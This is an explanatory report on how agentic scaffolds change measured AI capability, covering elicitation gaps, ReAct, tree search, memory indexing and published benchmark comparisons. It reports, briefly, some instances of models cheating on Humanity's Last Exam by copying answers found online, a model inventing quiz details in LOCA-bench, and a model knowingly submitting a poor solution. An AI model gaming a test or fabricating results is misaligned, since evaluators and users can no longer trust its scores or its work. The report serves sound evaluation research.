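# Whether evaluating AI models alone misses capabilities that appear in agentic scaffolds

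## What is being tested when a model is tested?

AI evaluation measures what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. Developers publish results when they release a model, and governments use them to judge whether a model could, for instance, help someone break into a computer network. Much of this evidence comes from asking a model questions and grading its answers. In daily use, however, models increasingly run inside larger software systems that can search the web, edit files, run programs and keep notes between sessions. A test of the model alone might miss abilities or habits that appear only when it runs inside such software. Whether it does depends first on what the test included.

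### From weights to agents

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed unless someone trains the network further. The finished model is a mathematical function that takes a text as input and outputs a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The file of weights does nothing by itself. To produce even one sentence, a program has to supply some text, run the network, pick a token according to the probabilities, add it to the text and run the network again.

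The software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and the loop in which it acts is the scaffold; many engineers say "harness". *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, draws the boundary at the weights and counts as scaffold every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. The usual parts are:

- prompts, meaning the standing instructions that precede a user's request;
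- tools, such as a calculator, a browser or a command line, together with the code that recognises a request for a tool and carries it out;
- context management, the rules for what to keep, shorten or drop when the record of the work outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once;
- memory, in the form of files or databases that survive the end of a session;
- calls to other models, or to further copies of the same one, which take over a sub-task or criticise a draft;
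- selection among attempts, where the software generates several answers and keeps one.

*SIA*'s distinction between weights and fixed code does not fit memory well. The notes an agent writes for later use are neither, but they affect what it does next.

There is no standard list of scaffold components. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses five (planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and self-review) and treats each as either on or off, which gives 32 configurations of one model even if the wording of the prompts stays the same. In their review of the field, *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) add limits on the number of steps, isolation from the rest of the computer, human approval, logging and permission rules. They describe their account as a synthesis of recurring patterns, not a closed definition.

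An agent is a model running in a scaffold that turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as files, websites, a game, other agents or people. When a coding agent repairs a bug, for example, the model might output a command to run the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command, the tests fail with an error message, and the scaffold adds that message to the model's next input. Some definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "agent" for an AI that plans and acts with little to no human oversight, which would exclude a coding assistant that waits for approval at every step.

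The word "system" covers the model, its scaffold and any safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain replies, as they run together.

### One model, three scores

A tester who wants to know how well a model multiplies might pose the problem 4,817 × 3,926 in three ways. If the tester requires the answer at once, the model has to produce the leading digits of 18,911,542 without having written down any intermediate result. If the tester asks for the working, the model can write the partial products 14,451,000, 4,335,300, 96,340 and 28,902 before adding them up. If the tester allows written working and also supplies a calculator, the model only has to enter the right numbers and copy the result.

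All three arrangements use the same weights, but they will probably score differently over a few hundred such problems. A tester therefore can't say how good "the model" is at multiplication without specifying the arrangement.

The immediate answer does not show the model's ability alone, because it also depends on choices the tester must make to get any text to mark. The prompt includes an instruction that makes the task harder. The tester also chooses a sampling method, the rule for picking a token from the probabilities, which either always takes the most probable token or draws one at random, favouring the probable ones. Finally, the tester sets a maximum length for the reply and decides how to find the answer in it.

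Most testers overlook some of these choices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that the same weights can behave differently under different inference engines, the programs that run a network on a server. They add that one provider's content filter may block a prompt that another provider lets through. In the results table, a blocked prompt looks the same as a wrong answer.

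Published evaluations often omit even the most basic of these settings. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this on or off. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models, found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on such models, and 2.2% of abstracts, disclosed which setting the researchers had used. The paper concludes that a capability claim without its settings is a claim about one test configuration, and the arithmetic example supports this.

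### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about a model comes in four kinds, which run from the weights to the finished product.

Facts about a model's weights are the furthest removed from how the model is used. One such fact is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Others come from inspecting the network's internals, where researchers trace how it arrives at "Paris" as the continuation of "The capital of France is". Neither involves a task that the model could pass or fail.

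In the most familiar kind of test, a model answers multiple-choice or short open questions, and its answers are checked against a key. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses automated tests of this kind for scientific knowledge because they keep pace with new releases, but warns that they can be hard to interpret. It has also run experiments on whether a language model helps a person with a scientific task. These experiments measure practical help directly, but they are slow and expensive.

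A model-only evaluation is based on facts about the model's weights or on its direct answers, without tools, lasting memory or an action loop. The model can write out its working in such an evaluation, since it is still only producing text in reply to a question. If it is given a calculator, the evaluation is no longer model-only, because software has to carry out the model's request and return the result.

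A minimal action loop is the simplest setup that lets a model act and see what happens. In ReAct, the best-known version, the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a floor below which a system has no loop, tool or memory and cannot operate as an agent. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do unaided, set a slightly higher minimum in its guidelines, which call for written reasoning, a command line whose output the model can read, and some way of managing tasks too long for the context window.

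The system as deployed has everything the user's version has, including safeguards and permissions. Zhou and colleagues note that the coding agent Claude Code has permission modes ranging from fully autonomous execution to human approval of every tool call. A result in one mode may therefore not hold in another. The environment may also change between tests. Zhu and colleagues cite BrowseComp, a test of web research that runs on the live internet. When other researchers saved a fixed copy of the pages, they found that a substantial portion of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

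Evidence from the deployed system is closest to the conditions of use but the hardest to attribute, because any part of the system may have produced the result. Zhu and colleagues therefore separate the question of which model contributes more when all use the same scaffold from the question of which product performs best end to end. Published scores often combine the two. They want a common scaffold for comparisons between models but would leave product designers free to choose their own. That rule is sensible for ranking models, but it does not show what each model could do in a scaffold built to suit it.

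### The best score over all systems

When developers report a benchmark result, they have usually tried several prompts, sampling methods and scaffolds and kept the best. An idealised description of the number they publish is:

reported score(*m*) ≈ max score(*s*), over all *s* in *S*(*m*)

Here *m* is the model, *S*(*m*) is the set of all systems that someone could build on *m* within the rules of the test, and score(*s*) is the success rate of system *s*. For example, a mathematics test that forbids calculators excludes every system with a calculator from *S*(*m*).

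The approximation is only as good as the search used to find it. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a composite case in which clinicians test a small, cheap model with a plain prompt, no reasoning mode and no web search, and report that language models fail at diagnosis. Such a study would measure only one element of *S*(*m*), and probably a poor one.

Even a diligent search over scaffolds covers only a small part of *S*(*m*), because the prompt alone can be any text that fits in the context window. Since the systems the tester actually tried, *T*, all belong to *S*(*m*), the best score in *T* is a lower bound on the best score in *S*(*m*), which means the model can do at least this well. The two scores are equal only if *T* contains a best system, and the tester cannot tell from the scores in *T* whether it does.

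The bound holds for true success rates, but not always for measured scores. A tester who runs twenty noisy configurations and reports only the highest-scoring one will overstate what that configuration can do, and the overstatement will be larger if the model's training data included the answers. METR therefore has evaluators tune their agents on one set of tasks and score them on another, and it treats a much higher score on the tuning set as a possible sign of overfitting.

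Elicitation is the work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is what remains undone, the difference between a measured score and the best score that the same model could reach in any permitted scaffold:

elicitation gap = max score(*s*), over all *s* in *S*(*m*), minus the measured score

Suppose the three arithmetic arrangements scored 40%, 75% and 98%. A tester who ran only the immediate-answer version would have a gap of at least 35 points if the rules forbid calculators and at least 58 if they allow them. These figures are lower bounds because the maximum is unknown and someone may later find a better prompt.

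*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a similar real case from the same year. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error in programs) in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In a scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first result was therefore at least 66 percentage points below what the model could do in a scaffold, or 95 if repeated attempts are allowed. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and one striking case does not establish how large the gap usually is.

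How much elicitation is enough is a matter of judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, aims to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but concedes that there is no clear boundary because further improvement is always possible. METR separates spurious failures from real ones. If a bug in the agent's code cut off the task instructions, the failure is spurious, and the tester should fix the bug or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and honest attempts to fix this on the tuning tasks did not help, the failure is real. METR presented these categories as informed guesses from experience, not yet confirmed by experiment.

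Both organisations also count fine-tuning, a short round of further training, as elicitation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking the tester is testing a different model. The definition of the gap above holds the weights fixed, so it is narrower than theirs and isolates what the scaffold contributes. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that don't change the weights, including better prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise one another. It cites research in which improvements made after training had the same effect as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold.

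One objection is that not all of this should be credited to the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that it can be unclear whether a scaffold has revealed an ability the model already had or produced a new one, and that testers may overestimate the model as a result. The objection is clearly right about the calculator, which does the multiplication itself, but much less clearly right about written working. The distinction matters little for finding out what the system can do, but it matters a good deal for predicting how the same model will perform in a different scaffold.

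### Capability and propensity

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a system would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. An agent may be able to delete a company's backups but never do so, or it may habitually delete files it was only asked to read.

The two call for different measurements. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

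*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, *b* the difficulty of the task and *a* the steepness of the curve. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, θ stands for the strength of a tendency, and the task has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* between which the tendency does no harm:

*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

The factor *A* scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle of the band. One of their items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless test-taker picks the $500 option and an over-cautious one picks the $10, and both get the item wrong even though they could do the arithmetic.

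In their experiments, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, made easy so that ability would not affect the results, so it is unclear how well the estimates apply to an agent carrying out a task. The researchers also shifted the models' propensities on purpose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on this method, describes how to do so with system prompts, the standing instructions in a scaffold. Propensity can therefore change with the system while the weights stay the same, as the arithmetic score did.

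A test can miss a capability or a propensity. METR lists refusals among its spurious failures. A model that declines a task on ethical grounds scores zero, and a reader may mistake its propensity to refuse for a missing capability. A good score doesn't establish propensity either, since it comes from a run in which somebody asked for the behaviour. The maximum in the formula above, the best score of any system on *m*, shows what people could make the model do. It doesn't measure propensity, which is how often a particular system does something in the circumstances it actually meets.

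Asking a model what it would do is the easiest substitute for observing what it does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent differs from the bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, so the model's answer about a situation may be a poor guide to how the agent would act in it. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as empirically open.

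## How can a scaffold change what the same model can do?

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it determines what text the model receives, how many times the model runs and what happens to its output. These choices can turn a task that the model nearly always fails into one that it usually completes, and occasionally they do the opposite.

### One task in a ReAct loop

Suppose a company keeps its orders in a spreadsheet with 3,000 rows, and someone asks an agent which customer spent the most in March and how much that came to in euros. The agent runs in a ReAct loop and has one tool, a command line where it can run short programs. The agent might need to call the model four times.

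| Call | What the scaffold adds to the model's input | What the model outputs | What stays outside the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, a description of the tool, the question | A note that it needs the column headings, and a command to print the first five rows | All 3,000 rows |
| 2 | The note, the command and the five rows, with columns for customer, date, amount and currency | A program that adds up each customer's March orders | The other 2,995 rows |
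| 3 | The program and an error message, because some amounts contain commas | A corrected program | The other 2,995 rows |
| 4 | The corrected program and its one line of output, "Harlow Ltd 48,310.75" | The final answer: Harlow Ltd, €48,310.75 | The other 2,995 rows and every other customer's total |

The network retains nothing from one call to the next. By the fourth call, the problem with the commas can influence its output only because the scaffold has sent the whole record again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, the paper that introduced the loop, write the record at step *t* as

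*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation from the environment and each *a* is an action. The paper's innovation was to let the model write thoughts between its actions. A thought doesn't touch the spreadsheet and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the record and can therefore affect every later action.

The record gets longer with each call. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the input to the fiftieth call is about 100,000 tokens, and the input to all fifty calls totals about 2.55 million. Records from real deployments are also messier than this one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* includes a sample input that combines office chat, an email, a fire-safety policy and a file listing in one text, and the only fact that matters is in the email.

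The final answer in the spreadsheet example is wrong because some of Harlow's orders were in dollars and the program added them to the euros. Nothing crashed, so no error message came back.

### The same task with a planner, an actor and a rater

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a scaffold that divides the work among three roles. The same model fills all three, with different instructions and tools for each.

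On the spreadsheet task, the scaffold would call the planner first. The planner has no tools and receives the question with an instruction to write a short plan without trying to solve the task. It might plan to inspect the columns, total the March orders by customer and report the largest total. The actor receives the question and this plan, and can use a command line, Python, web search and a text editor. It works through the plan much as the ReAct agent does and submits €48,310.75.

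The scaffold then calls the rater, which reviews the answer without an answer key and returns a verdict of done or not done, with a short reason if more work is needed. In a good run, its reason would be that the answer should be in euros and the program ignored the currency column. The planner receives that reason along with the earlier turns and writes a new plan for the actor to separate the currencies, look up the exchange rate and add the totals again. The extra calls add a plan and a criticism to the record, while most of the spreadsheet stays outside the input, as before.

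METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes Triframe, a scaffold that uses similar roles before every action. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold runs only the highest-rated one. Starace's rater, by contrast, sees an answer after the work is finished. The timing matters when an action is irreversible, since an objection to deleting a backup is useful only if it comes before the deletion.

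### Feedback and correction

Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

or 7.7%. Now suppose that a check after each step catches 90% of errors and allows one retry. A step can succeed at once, or it can fail, be caught and succeed the second time:

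0.95 + (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.99275

Each step now succeeds 99.3% of the time, so the whole 50-step task succeeds about 70% of the time (0.99275⁵⁰ ≈ 0.695), even though the model is no better at any single attempt than before.

This improvement depends on how good the check and the retry are. If the model tends to repeat its misunderstanding and only half of the retries succeed, the success rate for the whole task falls from 70% to 25%. If the retries are sound but the check also rejects 10% of correct steps, the rate falls from 70% to 55%. Error messages take little compute and are usually right, but they only catch mistakes that stop a program from running. A rater can catch other mistakes, but it runs on the same weights as the actor and may well miss the same things.

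In the *ReAct* experiments, feedback removed one kind of error while another became more common. Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They read 50 failed attempts in which the model reasoned without tools and 50 in which it used the ReAct loop, which let it search Wikipedia. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of those in the loop. But other reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model sometimes repeated the same thought and action without making progress. Overall, the model scored slightly lower in the loop (27.4%) than without tools (29.4%). On a second test, which asked whether Wikipedia supported a claim, it scored higher in the loop (60.9%) than without tools (56.3%).

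Starace reports how often agents recovered from errors on the harder of two levels of GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Among attempts with at least one failed tool call, an average of 38% still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, compared with 57% with the planner, actor and rater. The difference is consistent with the rater's checks working, but it is weak evidence because the ReAct version also had somewhat different tools, and Starace doesn't claim to have identified the mechanism.

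### Many attempts and one answer

A scaffold can also restart the whole task. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

The user still needs to know which attempt is correct. On average, 2.5 of the 50 attempts are correct, so a scaffold that picks one at random is right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. If a check accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, a random pick from the accepted answers is right about 34% of the time. Only a perfect check reaches the full 92%, which is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. A thorough set of tests gives software a nearly perfect check, but legal opinions and research plans usually have no check that reliable.

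An early experiment with GPT-4 illustrates both the value of selection and a flaw in this calculation. In the Game of 24, a player receives four numbers and has to combine them with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tried several arrangements of GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games:

| Arrangement | Games solved |
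|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Written working | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 with written working | 9.0% |
| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 33% |
| Any of 100 answers with written working correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74% |

When the model wrote out its working, at least one of its 100 attempts was correct in 49% of games, but a majority vote picked the correct answer in only 9%. Gaining the other 40 percentage points would require a way to recognise the correct answer among the attempts.

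The 49% is also much lower than the 98% that the simple formula predicts if every attempt at every game has a 4% chance of success. The 4% is an average across games, and GPT-4 solved some of them fairly often and about half of them not once in 100 attempts. Repetition helps much less when failures are concentrated on particular tasks, and a tester can't detect that concentration from the average score alone.

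Tree search checks partial solutions instead of complete ones. The scaffold asks the model for possible first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. For each resulting position, it asks the model three times whether 24 can still be reached, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The scaffold keeps the five most promising positions and repeats the process for the next move. When GPT-4 wrote out its working in a single pass, about 60% of its attempts had already gone wrong at the first move. A single pass could not go back and change that move, but the tree search still had other first moves to continue from.

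### Memory outside the model

A long task soon produces more notes than a model can usefully take in at once. A scaffold can move the notes into files and let the model fetch what it needs. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) uses a result from database theory to work out how much the organisation of those files matters.

The paper treats the context window as a single page, meaning a block of text that the model can read in one step, and the store as *N* such pages. If nothing reveals what a page contains before the model reads it, the page it wants could be anywhere. Finding it takes up to *N* reads, or (*N* + 1)/2 on average if the order is random. With an index, the first page lists *b* ranges of keys, each pointing to a further index page that divides its range into *b* smaller ones. Every read then reduces the number of candidates by a factor of *b*, so the model needs at most

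⌈log_*b* *N*⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million pages and *b* = 100, that is four reads instead of an average of about 500,000. The difference accumulates if the agent adds a page at every step and also looks something up at every step. Over *T* steps, the total number of reads grows in proportion to *T*² without an index, but only to *T* log *T* with one.

The proof assumes that somebody has built the index and keeps it up to date, that the keys have an order, that the agent knows exactly which key it wants, and that it follows the right branch every time. It also compares the index with unindexed reading, which Mainen describes as a worst case. An agent with an ordinary text-search command already does better than that. Most importantly, the theorem is about how much work it takes to find a page, not whether a model will reason correctly once it has the page.

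Mainen tested some of these assumptions by having GPT-4o-mini find the value that belonged to a key, with ten random entries on each page. With 500 entries, the model read a median of 21 pages without an index and one page with it. When Mainen scrambled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the model was evidently relying on it. Sorting the pages without an index did not help GPT-4o-mini at that size. The much stronger GPT-5.4 needed only five reads to search the sorted pages, and an index reduced that to one.

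With 200 encyclopedia entries and a two-level index, however, GPT-4o-mini answered only 27% of questions correctly, and in most trials it used up its token budget without reading any pages of entries. Mainen's explanation is that the model recognised the subject and answered from its training instead of looking the answers up. But familiar content can't be the whole reason, because the same model scored 100% on the same number of encyclopedia entries with a simpler, one-level index. It is unknown whether current models would fail in the same way. The experiments also leave open whether a model can build a good index to its own notes, which a working agent would have to do.

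Zhou and colleagues say such a store turns recall into recognition. A shopper with a list only has to read the items, though their memory is no better. Mainen goes further and treats a model and its files as a single cognitive system, but the count of page reads doesn't depend on that view.

### Tools and the source of a gain

In the spreadsheet example, the model writes a program and the computer does the arithmetic. Programs can also take over much larger parts of a task. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on office tasks with simulated email, course websites, shops and databases, and varies how much material they have to go through. With about 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of tasks in a ReAct scaffold. The researchers then let it write programs that called the other tools and returned only the final result, so a program could go through every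 page of a shop's catalogue without any of those pages entering the model's input. The model's score rose to 40.0% with the researchers' own version of this feature and to 49.3% with the version from Anthropic, the model's developer.

A scaffold can improve a model's results by helping it use ability already in its weights. For example, a clearer prompt may remove a misunderstanding that kept the model from using a skill it had. A scaffold can also supply ability through a tool, such as a calculator, or use extra computation. Repeated attempts, raters and tree search may add no new skill and simply run the same network many more times.

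A higher score alone doesn't show how the scaffold raised it. Suppose someone reports only that a new scaffold raised a model's result on the Game of 24 from 7% to 74%. The scaffold might have corrected an ambiguous instruction, drawn many attempts and used a simple program to pick out any that equalled 24, or passed some of the games to a program that solves them outright. A solver is easy to write because at each stage it only has to choose two of the remaining numbers and combine them in one of six ways, which makes 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. Any model able to call the solver could score close to 100%, and that score would be very little evidence of the model's own skill at the game.

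The actual experiment used no such tool. GPT-4 produced both the moves and the judgements about them, so the abilities that the search drew on were in the model's weights. The gain also required much more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 positions per game with four model calls for each, or about 280 calls instead of one. The extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since 100 complete attempts with perfect selection reached only 49%. But the calls differed in length as well as number, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from organising them as a tree.

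Researchers can credit the wrong part of a scaffold even when they know everything that went into it. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined ReAct on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. It concluded that the good results came from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks, not from alternating between thoughts and actions, and that changes as small as replacing words with synonyms could worsen them. If that is right, part of the ability came from whoever wrote the examples, and the gain would not carry over to tasks without such examples.

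To separate these sources, a tester has to change one thing at a time, for example by taking away the tool, giving the plain model the same number of calls as the scaffold, or replacing the examples with less similar ones. Whether a gain carries over to another product depends on its source. For example, a gain that took 280 calls disappears when the user will pay for only one call.

### How a scaffold can make a model worse

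In LOCA-bench, a more elaborate scaffold also did worse than a simple one. When Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Agent, Anthropic's own agent scaffold, its score on tasks with 128,000 tokens of material fell from 34.0% to 26.7%. Claude Agent lets a model launch subagents, which are further copies that each do part of the work. On tasks involving a course website, the model launched many subagents to collect information about quizzes and assignments but didn't give them the tools to reach it. They returned nothing useful, and the failed attempts took up much of the available context before the model started again and did the work itself. It became less careful as the record grew, and eventually made up some of the quiz and assignment details.

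The drop amounts to five or six of the 75 tasks at that length, so it could be partly due to chance. The records of the runs are better evidence than the score because they show how performance suffered. A feature that might have saved context used it up instead because the model could not operate it correctly.

Planning features can also hurt performance. In one run that METR examined, Claude Opus 4.5 was working in Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The model made a four-step plan, realized only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. On a task with a limited number of queries, the same model and scaffold several times used up most of them in an automated script that failed to print the results.

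Sometimes a model fails a task mainly because parts of its scaffold are incompatible. In Starace's study, the software saved space by removing old tool calls from the conversation, including some that contained web addresses. Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages then returned an error for addresses that no longer appeared there. Starace counted 314 attempts that ended after such an error.

The same addition to a scaffold can also help one model and harm another, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found when they compared scaffolds across models and tasks. One feature that Zeng and colleagues tested shows the model, after each tool call, how much of its context is left. With this feature, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

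## How much do scores change with the scaffold?

The most direct way to find out what a model-only evaluation misses is to run the same model on the same test with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes several such comparisons. Tools made almost no difference in some of them and nearly tripled the score in one.

### With and without tools

| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
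|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMath | Research-level mathematics with a final answer | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| GDP.pdf | Professional questions about long documents | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions from dozens of subjects | 56.3% | 64.7% |
| BenchCAD | Code that reproduces a machine part from pictures | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Chartography | Values read from specialised charts | 29.6% | 83.0% |

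The BenchCAD score is the volume the model's shape shares with the real part, divided by the volume the two cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1.

On ArxivMath, Opus 5 made four attempts at each of 49 problems, and the gain from tools amounts to one more correct answer in 196 attempts. On Chartography, the model had to read charts such as wind roses and Kaplan–Meier curves, and an answer counted only if it fell within a range that experts had set for that chart. With tools, the model had the image as a file and could run programs and crop pictures, so it could enlarge part of a chart or measure it instead of estimating by eye. More computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain on Chartography, since Anthropic found that on charts and machine parts the model scored much higher with tools than with reasoning alone, at the same or lower cost.

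The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret because the tools included web search. Some of it may come from looking up facts the model didn't know, and some from finding pages that discuss the exam. Anthropic blocked known sources of that kind and had another model read the transcripts for copied answers. Such checks can miss cases. An improved detector found three more instances of cheating by the older Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%.

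Models from other companies also score higher on the same exam with tools. *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, lists a rise from 39.8% to 52.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 44.4% to 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores, lists a rise from 42.7% to 60.0% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, based on DeepSeek's own figures. The developers may have used different tools, so the sizes of these gains aren't comparable.

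Tools can also change which model scores higher. On BenchCAD, Opus 5 was slightly behind Claude Mythos 5 without tools (0.366 against 0.378) but far ahead with them (0.821 against 0.678). On GDP.pdf, Mythos 5 led only when both models had tools. A tester who saw only the scores without tools would have concluded that the two models were about equally good at reproducing machine parts, and missed a large difference between the agents built on them.

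In mathematics, by contrast, a model-only evaluation can already show very high ability. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with no tools or agent scaffold. Human experts graded one proof per problem and gave all six full marks, for a total of 42 points. The gold-medal threshold was 29.

Some tests can't be run on a model without tools, which can only write a reply. OSWorld 2.0, for example, gives an agent up to 500 mouse and keyboard actions to complete a task on a live computer, and Opus 5 succeeded on 70.6% of first attempts. The pairs in the table therefore come only from tasks that can be posed as a question, which leaves out much of what people use agents for.

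### Coding products against simpler scaffolds

Most published research on scaffolds compares one scaffold with another. Both scaffolds give the model tools and an action loop, so the results show how much the choice of scaffold matters once a model is running as an agent, which is a narrower question than what a model-only evaluation misses.

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which their makers have optimised for their own models, do better than METR's general scaffolds. It compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5, by measuring each agent's time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it.

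METR then resampled the results at random many times, a method called the bootstrap, and counted how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Each model had the same token budget in both of its scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's score had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, and METR was concerned that the budget might be too small. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own scaffolds. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

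The comparison has several other limitations, most of which METR points out itself:

- METR tested GPT-5 in Codex, not GPT-5-Codex, which might use that scaffold much better. METR doubts that the switch would more than double the time horizon, but a gain of somewhat less than that would still be large.
- The software that connected the two products to METR's tests was still rough, and an instruction not to give up early might have improved the results moderately.
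- People mostly use both products interactively and check on the work as it goes along, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.
- A nearly even bootstrap result means that the two estimates were close. The true time horizons could still differ by a moderate amount.

METR's own scaffolds were also strong baselines. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the scaffold that worked better for its model. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code and Codex with other models had found no major improvement either.

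A newer result is consistent with this. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% in Codex and 37.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a general scaffold. But the benchmark's evaluators ran the first test and Anthropic ran the second on its own computing setup, so the scaffold was not the only difference.

*SWE-Test* (2026) reports the opposite result on a benchmark in which agents look for vulnerabilities by finding inputs that reach a chosen part of a program. Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of tasks in the general scaffold Terminus 2 and 16.7% in its developer's own scaffold. Qwen3.7-Max passed none in Terminus 2 and 13.3% in its developer's scaffold. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls in Terminus 2, and more requests to the program that checked its inputs, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain its lower score there. These results cover only two models on one benchmark, as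 the paper cautions, but they show that METR's result doesn't hold for every model and task.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They built software that can connect many different agents to nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and that records the cost of every run. They used it to run nine models through 21,730 attempts at tasks, for about $40,000. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold.

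On two of the benchmarks, the researchers tested both a scaffold made for the task and a generalist scaffold that they used across several benchmarks. CORE-Agent, whose prompts direct a model to reproduce the results of scientific papers, beat the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard. SWE-Agent, which has its own commands for editing code, beat it in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

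Kapoor and colleagues dropped a third comparison, on a test of airline customer service, after they discovered from the logs that the task-specific scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test. A score from that scaffold would have exaggerated what the model could do on new tasks.

In their most striking example of a cost difference, two web agents scored within two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577. The cheaper agent used GPT-5 and the more expensive one used Claude Sonnet 4. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the cost difference came from the scaffold.

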